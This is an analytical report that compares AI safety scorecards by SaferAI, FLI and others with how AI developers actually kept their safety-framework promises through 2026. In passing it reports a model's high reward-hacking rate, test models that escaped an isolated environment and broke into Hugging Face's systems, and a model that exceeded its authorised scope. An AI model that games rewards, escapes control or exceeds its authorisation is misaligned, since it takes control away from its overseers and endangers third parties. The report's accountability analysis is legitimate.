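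SaferAI's raters read descriptions of safeguards and did not inspect the safeguards themselves, but the wording of their scale makes this easy to forget. A score of 90% applies to criteria where "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that 100% in the July 2025 round meant a company had implemented safeguards in an exemplary way.

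Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should document the practices being scored, so a low score is a fair criticism even of a company that behaves well in private. This argument is reasonable if the scores are meant for public accountability, since regulators cannot enforce a practice nobody has told them about. The scores are less helpful to a customer who wants to know which of two companies is more careful.

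### What FLI's experts grade

FLI uses a much wider range of evidence. The latest edition of its index, Summer 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. FLI's staff collected company documents, press reports, benchmark results and survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. The experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, with no set weights for the indicators within a domain. FLI averaged their grades for each domain and gave the six domains equal weight in the overall grade.

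Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and the other five companies all scored below 0.9. Anthropic had the best score in every domain in FLI's previous edition. In this one it led five domains, and OpenAI led on risk assessment.

The table sorts the 37 indicators by the five kinds of evidence described at the start. The last column shows the estimated share of the overall grade that depends on each kind, assuming that experts weighted all indicators within a domain equally.

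| Kind of evidence | Number of indicators | Examples | Estimated share of grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement or submission | 5 | Signing the EU's Code of Practice | 8% |
| Written policy or public statement | 11 | A safety framework; a whistleblowing policy | 38% |
| Process the company reports | 12 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; rewards for finding flaws | 32% |
| Perception measure | 0 | None | 0% |
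| Independently recorded act or outcome | 9 | Safety benchmarks; positions on AI legislation | 21% |

On this estimate, declarations make up nearly half of the grade and independent records about a fifth. Several indicators could go in more than one row. For instance, two in the third row concern testing or review by outsiders, and moving them to the last row would raise that row's share to about 27%. The indicator on whether employees feel safe reporting concerns is not a perception measure, because the experts judge it from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents rather than a poll of staff.

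The five endorsements and submissions make up half of the Information Sharing domain. Three are signatures on the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. The other two record whether a company sent a report to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme, and whether it answered FLI's own survey.

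A company that ignores the survey can therefore be hurt twice, because it misses credit for responding and leaves the experts with less evidence elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it. Mistral, which came last, objected that FLI's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Unlike many of its competitors, Mistral lets users download and modify its models. But that does not obviously explain why it has not published a safety framework, since Meta has released open models and published one.

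Leaving out the Safety Frameworks domain and averaging the other five gives a rough test of whether the framework grades distort FLI's ranking. The order stays almost the same. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, originally only 0.01 apart, become too close to separate, as do xAI and DeepSeek. Every other company keeps its place.

The Risk Assessment grades follow the framework grades closely, with a correlation of about 0.95 between companies' ranks in the two domains. Companies that write detailed frameworks also report more testing, which is encouraging if the testing is good. FLI says the Risk Assessment domain covers assessments a company has carried out, not those it has promised. But most of the evidence comes from the companies, and FLI says it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

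### Do better frameworks go with less harm?

FLI's Current Harms domain relies less on companies' own accounts. Its nine indicators include four safety benchmarks, a company's record of serious incidents and the company's military work. Comparing scores in this domain with scores in Safety Frameworks gives a rough test of whether companies with better documents also have better results.

FLI uses the American grading system, in which a B- is worth 2.7 points, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. The table converts the grades to points and ranks the companies in each domain. Companies with the same grade are each given the average of the ranks they occupy.

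| Company | Safety Frameworks | Rank | Current Harms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | 1 | B- (2.7) | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | 2 | C (2.0) | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | 3 | C (2.0) | 2.5 |
| Meta | C- (1.7) | 4 | D- (0.7) | 6.5 |
| xAI | D (1.0) | 5 | F (0) | 8.5 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | C- (1.7) | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.7) | 6.5 | C- (1.7) | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | 8.5 | D- (0.7) | 6.5 |
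| Mistral | F (0) | 8.5 | F (0) | 8.5 |

The squared differences between each company's two ranks add up to 31. If the two orders were unrelated, the total would average 117. The rank correlation is therefore approximately 1 − 31/117, or 0.74.

That is a fairly strong relationship, but it comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which hold the top three places in both domains. Among the other six companies, the correlation is 0.06. Those six form 15 pairs, 11 of which are not tied in either domain. The two companies are in the same order in both domains in six of those 11 pairs and in opposite orders in five, about what chance would produce.

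Meta and xAI did better on their frameworks than on harms. Reviewers praised the threat modelling in Meta's framework, but one called the company notorious on children's safety and cited a jury finding of $375 million. xAI got a D for its framework and an F for harms, after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images, including of minors.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the opposite pattern. Neither has published a framework, and they received little credit, only for signing other commitments and having dedicated safety teams. But both got a C- for harms, which put them ahead of Meta. Chinese law may partly explain these grades, because it requires developers to assess security before release and to make models refuse certain requests. FLI attributes the two companies' ratings largely to this regulatory environment. If FLI is right, the companies resemble public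 universities that protect speech because the law requires it.

Nine companies are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If they were a random sample, these grades would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. FLI also appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, since OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C and a C+ requires 2.3. An F can therefore cover any score from zero to almost 0.7, so some companies with the same grade may have different scores.

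The same panel also graded both domains, and every panellist received the evidence for all six. A panellist impressed by Anthropic's framework may have judged its incidents more kindly, which would make documents look more informative than they are. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check for this or see how much the panellists disagreed.

Scorecards also rely on benchmarks as a proxy for much of the harm that models do, and FLI regards good benchmark results as a minimum rather than a full picture. Safety frameworks deal with severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so Meta could fail to protect children on its platforms without breaking any promise in its framework. Meta's two grades suggest that a good framework is a poor guide to a company's wider safety record, but they do not show that Meta ignored its framework.

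### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI puts Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%, according to Stelling and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the evidence each scorecard considers, since AI Lab Watch covers many safety practices outside the frameworks, such as published safety research, and SaferAI does not.

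Meta did well with SaferAI because its framework is specific. It describes concrete threat scenarios, including an automated attack on a large company's well-defended computer network. The framework scored 41% on risk modelling, the highest of the 12. Google DeepMind lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

SaferAI's one-point difference also depends on how it weights its four dimensions. Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment and lower on the other three. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three were weighted equally, Google DeepMind would be narrowly ahead. On SaferAI's evidence, the two are better described as tied, while AI Lab Watch and FLI both found a clear gap.

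SaferAI's first assessment ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, the reverse of its later ranking. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reports that the first assessment called Google DeepMind's risk management "weak" and Meta's "very weak". At that time, SaferAI still counted system cards and research. Its later decision not to count them probably contributed to the reversal, but companies also published new frameworks between the two assessments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping that evidence.

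For the Safety Frameworks domain, FLI used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but left the scoring to its own panel of experts. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. So raters can disagree about the order even when they assess only frameworks. Timing may be part of the reason, since Google DeepMind had updated its framework. The experts may also have given less weight to exact wording than SaferAI did.

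Because the scorecards share evidence, agreement between them is also weaker confirmation than it seems. FLI uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research and SaferAI's work on frameworks, so the three rankings are not independent when they all place Google DeepMind ahead of another company.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the assessments complement each other because they measure different things. Their argument is reasonable for readers who know what each one covers, but people who see only the totals in a newspaper cannot tell what was measured.

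Scoring conduct alone wouldn't produce a single correct ranking either. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a tracker of how models behave on 17 benchmarks. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task) rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for the best OpenAI model. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google DeepMind could therefore look careful or careless, depending on which model and behaviour a rater picked.

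### Scoring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they publish information about their foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. This information ranges from the data and computing power used to build a model to the model's effects after release. The paper *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that the index was meant to encourage developers to share more.

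*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

Disclosure is harder to classify as commitment or conduct than an endorsement or an incident. When a company publishes the amount of computing power used to train a model, that is conduct anyone can verify, but readers usually have to trust the company that the figure is correct. Disclosure also doesn't make a product safe. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a model can perform well even if its developer reveals little about it, or perform poorly even if its developer reveals a lot.

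Scoring companies on disclosure changes their order again. SaferAI and FLI both ranked OpenAI second, but among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions, OpenAI was second to last, behind AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Meta came last, after ranking first in the same group in 2023. The index places Google ahead of Meta, as do AI Lab Watch and FLI.

These scores depend a lot on how much work companies do for the index. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit reports on their practices and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, though they may well also be more open in general.

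The index offers some evidence that a scorecard can change what companies do. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. The index awarded points for disclosure, which was also what the raters wanted, so companies could not raise their scores without disclosing more.

The average fell back in 2025, partly because the test had become harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and added others, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

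Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the other companies, mostly because they revealed more about matters such as their usage policies. With 13 companies and a slight difference, this result is a weak basis for predicting what any one signatory will disclose.

### The raters' case for scoring documents

The best reason to score safety frameworks is that waiting for outcomes may be unacceptable. Airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible and because models can gain abilities quickly and unpredictably. If none of a company's models can yet help someone build a biological weapon, its clean record reveals little about how it would handle one that could, so a rater has to look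 at its plans.

Written plans also give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. If a framework states how much risk is too much, anyone can see when the company raises the limit. FLI's panel could criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause development only because the companies had made those promises in public. Companies that never promised to pause avoid that criticism, so it makes sense for a scorecard to mark them down for making no promise.

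Scoring the text of frameworks in detail helps companies that want to improve. A company that sees a rival's description of a risk officer's duties can copy it, and finds it harder to claim that such a commitment is impractical. The text also matters where a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own framework, as in California, because the wording helps determine what the regulator can enforce.

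These arguments support publishing an assessment of frameworks, but they do not show that companies with higher scores are safer. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the best existing provisions could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". FLI's grades support that assumption when the top three companies are compared with the other six, but give it almost no support among those six.

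FLI trusts companies' stated commitments less in its conclusions than in its choice of indicators. Based on public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, it called such commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its panel also urged that companies be held to their own words. These positions are compatible, because a promise can be poor evidence of what a company will do and still be the right standard for judging what it did. SaferAI scores a framework higher if it sets a measurable limit than if it promises to act "as appropriate", and a measurable limit also makes a later failure much easier to prove.

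## Have AI developers done what their safety frameworks said?

AI developers have clearly broken only a few of the promises in their safety frameworks. More often, they have rewritten a promise, or worded it so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether they kept it.

The table compares 12 promises with later events. "Kept" includes cases where the only account comes from the company. "Broken" means a deadline or release passed without the promised action. "Rewritten" means the company weakened or removed the promise, whether or not its behaviour changed. "Cannot be told" means the answer depends on unclear wording or facts the company has not published.

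| Promise | What happened | Company's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai: publish a safety framework by early 2025 | The deadline passed. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026 | Mistral: customers can add their own controls to open models | Broken |
| xAI: share the results of its safety tests | July 2025: released Grok 4 without a system card | None cited by SaferAI | Broken |
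| xAI: act at specific capability thresholds set out in a draft | August 2025: the final framework left them out | No clear justification, according to SaferAI | Rewritten |
| Google DeepMind: act if AI speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate | September 2025: replaced the figure with "substantially accelerating" | No clear justification, according to SaferAI | Rewritten |
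| Anthropic: stop training if safeguards are inadequate | February 2026: removed the promise to pause alone | A lone pause does little if rivals continue | Rewritten |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause near stated danger limits | July 2026: FLI reported that all three had weakened or voided the pledge | Some cite competitors' behaviour | Rewritten |
| OpenAI: no release of a High-risk model without safeguards against misuse | February 2026: released GPT-5.3-Codex with monitoring and restricted access | Treated the model as High as a precaution | Kept |
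| OpenAI: safeguards against a High-risk model acting deceptively | February 2026: released GPT-5.3-Codex, apparently without them | The wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were not required | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI: rate each new model from one to three in four risk categories | June to September 2026: three releases, with no ratings in their system cards, according to a watchdog | It used its main framework, which has different categories | Cannot be told |
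| OpenAI: "halt further development" of a model that reaches its Critical level | July 2026: models under test broke into another company's systems | Did not say whether they had reached that level | Cannot be told |
| OpenAI: safeguards before releasing a high-risk model | September 2026: named GPT-6 Astra Critical and restricted its cyber abilities | Isolating models is not enough on its own | Kept |
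| OpenAI: the same promise | Autumn 2026: held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Needed more time to meet its safety standards | Kept |

Watchdogs, journalists and raters chose these cases, so the number in each group does not show how often developers keep their commitments. Half the rows are about OpenAI, partly because its framework has named risk levels that critics can check.

### Missing frameworks and a missing system card

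The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest to judge, and Stelling and colleagues list the six signatories in the table as not having published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek have no framework either, but they didn't break a promise because they never signed the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's grades do not distinguish failing to keep a commitment from never making one. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F for safety frameworks. That is fair if the grade describes a company's policies, but it does not measure whether the company keeps its word. Because the institute's panel gave some credit for signing commitments, a company that signed and did not deliver could even outscore one that made no promise.

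In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral defended its open models by arguing that it is also risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. This argument doesn't explain why Mistral promised to publish a safety framework.

xAI's case is slightly more complicated. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that committed it to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 that July without a system card. xAI might argue that a draft was not yet binding. But if the draft did not count, xAI missed the Seoul deadline instead, because its final version did not appear until August.

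The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 had already exceeded on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI had promised to have outside experts test its safeguards, but the final version says only that it may give them fuller versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to "may notify". A rater who read only the August version would have found nothing for Grok 4 to breach, though the timing does not prove that xAI rewrote its framework to fit the model.

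### Four developers weaken their pledges to pause

Of the promises in a safety framework, a pledge to pause puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage, because rivals can catch up while it waits. Anthropic had described its framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it removed its promise to pause whether or not competitors did. The Future of Life Institute describes the replacement as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

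Anthropic argued that one careful developer achieves little by stopping if less careful ones carry on. The previous version of its framework already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protection had reached the same level of capability, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Stelling and colleagues single out the February rewrite as an example of openness, because Anthropic published a long explanation alongside it. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification.

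In July 2026, FLI reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that FLI has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could affect how harshly they grade a company, but they matter less for whether a pledge changed, because anyone can check that by comparing two versions of a published document.

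Stelling and colleagues, who work separately from FLI's panel, found similar provisions. Google DeepMind's newer framework lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the threshold does not apply if a rival's model could do the same.

Whether these changes made anyone less safe depends on what one company would have achieved by pausing alone. If rivals would have released an equally dangerous model a month later, the pause would have delayed the danger by a month. It might also have shown regulators and other companies that stopping was possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. The opposite worry is that each company will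 treat the last one's lower standard as its baseline, so standards keep falling across the industry.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI notes that each proposal depended on companies in several countries stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None promised to pause first. Two developers that each promise to pause once the other does can both keep their promises without ever pausing.

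### Why a rewritten promise is hard to score

Suppose events test ten of a developer's promises and it keeps eight, for a compliance rate of 80%. If it had deleted the other two beforehand and behaved the same way, its rate would be 100%. A developer that promised nothing would have no rate.

Scoring the text of a framework corrects for part of this. When xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their wording, SaferAI lowered their scores on the affected criteria, although neither company had necessarily changed what it did. A compliance score would have stayed the same or even risen, which is a good reason to assess what companies promise as well as whether they keep their promises.

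A rater could instead judge each company against the strictest version it ever published. That would stop companies from escaping a promise by deleting it, but it would also penalize them for correcting mistakes. Google DeepMind may have learned that it could not reliably measure whether AI had doubled the speed of research. If so, dropping the figure was honest. But outsiders can no longer tell when the company has reached the threshold, which makes the framework less useful for holding it to account.

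The date of a change and the reasons given for it help separate these cases. A revision made long before a release, with a list of changes and a reason for each, looks more like learning than one made just after a model has exceeded the old limit. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish such lists. They caution that a company can simplify its public document while tightening its private procedures, so even a clearly weaker document does not prove that the company is acting less carefully.

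Raters can also blur the difference between breaking a promise and falling short of a standard. FLI's press release for its December 2025 index is headlined *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), but its text reports that companies fell far short of "emerging global standards". A company that had promised very little could keep every promise and still fall short of those standards.

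### Disputes over what OpenAI promised

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two risk levels, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cyber risk. OpenAI said it was applying the safeguards for that level as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached it.

One set of safeguards is meant to prevent people from misusing the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release a High-risk model without these safeguards. OpenAI said those it used included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities. By its own account, OpenAI kept this promise, even though the model might not have needed the safeguards.

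The dispute is about a second set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed them only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

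OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had explained its intended meaning in the system card published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, denied that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. An outsider therefore cannot establish what the promise required or whether the model met the condition.

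The allegation matters legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no regulator appears to have ruled on the claim.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left an isolated test environment and, over several days, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This made the same promise harder for OpenAI to explain, because the models seemed to show the autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

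The July incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, describes one version of the threshold as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Several experts thought the models had met that threshold.

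Johnston agreed that, on a plain reading, the July incident crossed the threshold. But he noted that another version of the threshold refers to finding unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the incident might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead. Despite the threshold's seemingly precise wording, the people who had to apply it could not agree on whether the incident had crossed it.

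A third dispute began in September. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices met regulators' requirements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to. Capital, a Romanian business outlet, reported in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* that OpenAI was to rate each new model from one to three for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

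OpenAI said that it complied with the law, published its results in system cards and still used the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing severe risks. This reply identifies the system it used to assess the models, but not where readers could find the ratings. The Midas Project also says that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that the July incident had made most pressing. The claim about missing ratings is the watchdog's strongest, because anyone can check the system cards. It stays in the "cannot be told" group because OpenAI disputes what the May document required it to publish, and may have assigned ratings without publishing them.

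### Astra and the models OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct after July was stricter in some ways than its earlier promises. In August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because GPT-6 Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cyber risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

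These steps are better evidence than a new paragraph in a framework would be, because they use computing power and turn away customers, which makes them costly signals in Spence's sense. OpenAI also gave up some freedom by applying its own highest risk label, since regulators and critics are then more likely to ask whether its safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI then held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back and paused some internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Months earlier, FLI had observed that no company was committed to pausing first. A scorecard based only on the weakened pledges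 would not have predicted OpenAI's decision.

This evidence calls for caution because most of it comes from OpenAI, which chose the tests, judged the results and published its fullest account two days after California sued it. The restrictions also followed a public failure, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have done if the same test results had stayed private than of how it behaved under intense scrutiny. And because OpenAI rewrote the framework while deciding what to do about Astra, it is difficult to say which version of its promises it was keeping.

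### The 2023 White House commitments

The broadest attempt to check AI companies' promises covers commitments older than the safety frameworks. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

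The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording, each scored 0 or 1. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest. The disagreements came largely from vague promises, such as one to "empower" trust and safety teams, and from differences in how much detail companies published.

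The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Apple had had about five months to act on its commitments by the evidence cutoff, compared with at least 15 months for the others.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Their average score was 17% according to the paper's abstract but 22.9% according to its results section. The lower figure fits the paper's breakdown better. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, the most of any company. If Amazon and Google met one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%.

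These scores measure published evidence of conduct rather than conduct itself. Wang and colleagues used only information that companies had deliberately released, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. Yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. It might have good reason not to publish, since describing security measures can help an attacker.

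The method could also be too generous. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, to apply one standard to every company.

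The companies that signed first, in July 2023, scored an average of 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Two extra months seem too few to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their scores are not evidence that signing changed anything. The same selection problem affects universities that adopted the Chicago Statement because they were already tolerant.

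Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's assessment of frameworks, so their results can be compared.

| Company | White House commitments | Rank | SaferAI framework score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 1 | 33% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 | 34% | 1 |
| Google | 77% | 3 | 20% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 4 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Amazon | 67% | 5.5 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Meta | 67% | 5.5 | 21% | 3 |
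| Nvidia | 50% | 7 | 16% | 7 |
| Cohere | 43% | 8 | 8% | 8 |

The rank correlation is about 0.86. Companies that wrote better frameworks also published more evidence of keeping earlier promises.

Both scores come from documents the companies wrote, and a company with a large policy team can do well on both. The White House evidence also predates most of the frameworks that SaferAI assessed, so the framework scores did not predict anything. The comparison shows that companies are consistent in how much they publish, but showing that they are equally consistent in how they behave would require evidence they did not write themselves.

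### Did high scores predict conduct in 2026?

Such evidence appeared soon after FLI stopped collecting material for its index on 3 June 2026. From July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered outside systems. FLI had given those four companies its four highest overall grades. If incidents had struck four of its nine companies at random, the chance of their being the top four would have been 1 in 126.

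The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how often it runs risky tests, how often those tests go wrong, how likely it is to notice, and how likely it is to tell anyone. Only how often tests go wrong measures how careful the company is, so the result does not show that companies with good grades behave worse.

The table shows how misleading the count can be. The figures are invented.

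| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky tests in a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that go wrong | 0.2% | 1% |
| Share of failures noticed | 90% | 30% |
| Share of noticed failures disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Expected disclosed incidents | 1.8 | 0.15 |

Developer A is five times as careful in each test, yet it discloses 12 times as many incidents because it runs more tests, watches them more closely and admits what it finds. A developer could also have very poor security and a clean record if its models are too weak to break into anything.

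The four companies probably had more to disclose than the other five, because their models are among the most capable and the three with FLI's highest grades for risk assessment test extensively for dangerous abilities. The four may also be more candid, since all of them answered FLI's survey and four of the other five did not. So the lack of similar disclosures from Mistral or DeepSeek isn't good evidence that their testing is safer.

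Candour is only a partial explanation, though. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Because Hugging Face already knew, OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. OpenAI did later publish technical and independent reports, and said in November that it now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools. Raters would have had less evidence against OpenAI if it had withheld the details.

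The grades gave little warning of the incidents, but the accompanying comments were more useful. OpenAI had the best FLI result for risk assessment. In the same edition, FLI reported OpenAI's disclosure that external testing was complete only after broad use inside the company, and advised it to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing and internal use were related, so other companies may have the same weakness. SaferAI had found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of companies' plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%. Both raters had identified a weak area, but neither's overall ranking showed which companies would have trouble there.

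FLI's reviewers also judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, which had a reasonable policy but enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticising the company. Three of these four companies ranked in FLI's top four overall, behind Anthropic, which the reviewers did not name.

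California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its models had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the July attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

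OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google give that reply some support. They don't settle whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately, because a company can mislead people about how well it is handling a problem even when the rest of the industry shares that problem.

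*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the state served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. Internal records could show how many tests the company ran, what its monitoring detected and who decided to carry on, which may be better evidence than any scorecard has had. Raters would need the same information from OpenAI's competitors before they could say which company is the most careful.

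## What do studies of pledges in business and human rights show?

FLI has graded too few companies, over too short a period, to test statistically whether their declarations predict their conduct. Chemical manufacturers, investment managers and national governments have made pledges in larger numbers and for longer, and researchers have compared those that signed with those that did not. Those that merely signed seldom behaved better than those that did not, and sometimes behaved worse. Signers tended to behave better when outsiders could check whether they kept their pledges and act if they broke them.

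### Company ratings that follow disclosure

Many investors choose shares using scores that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) examined how two widely used sets of scores, KLD and Asset4, relate to how much companies disclosed, how much carbon they emitted and what penalties they had paid for breaking US federal law. The study used about 9,000 yearly observations of companies for each set.

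Companies that disclosed more had higher scores in both sets. Those that disclosed their direct carbon emissions had Asset4 scores about 4 points higher, but companies that emitted more per dollar of revenue did not score lower. Penalties were not significantly related to either score.

That last result is weaker than it sounds because the test compares each company with itself in other years. It can show whether a company's score falls as its penalties increase, but not whether habitual offenders always score below companies with clean records.

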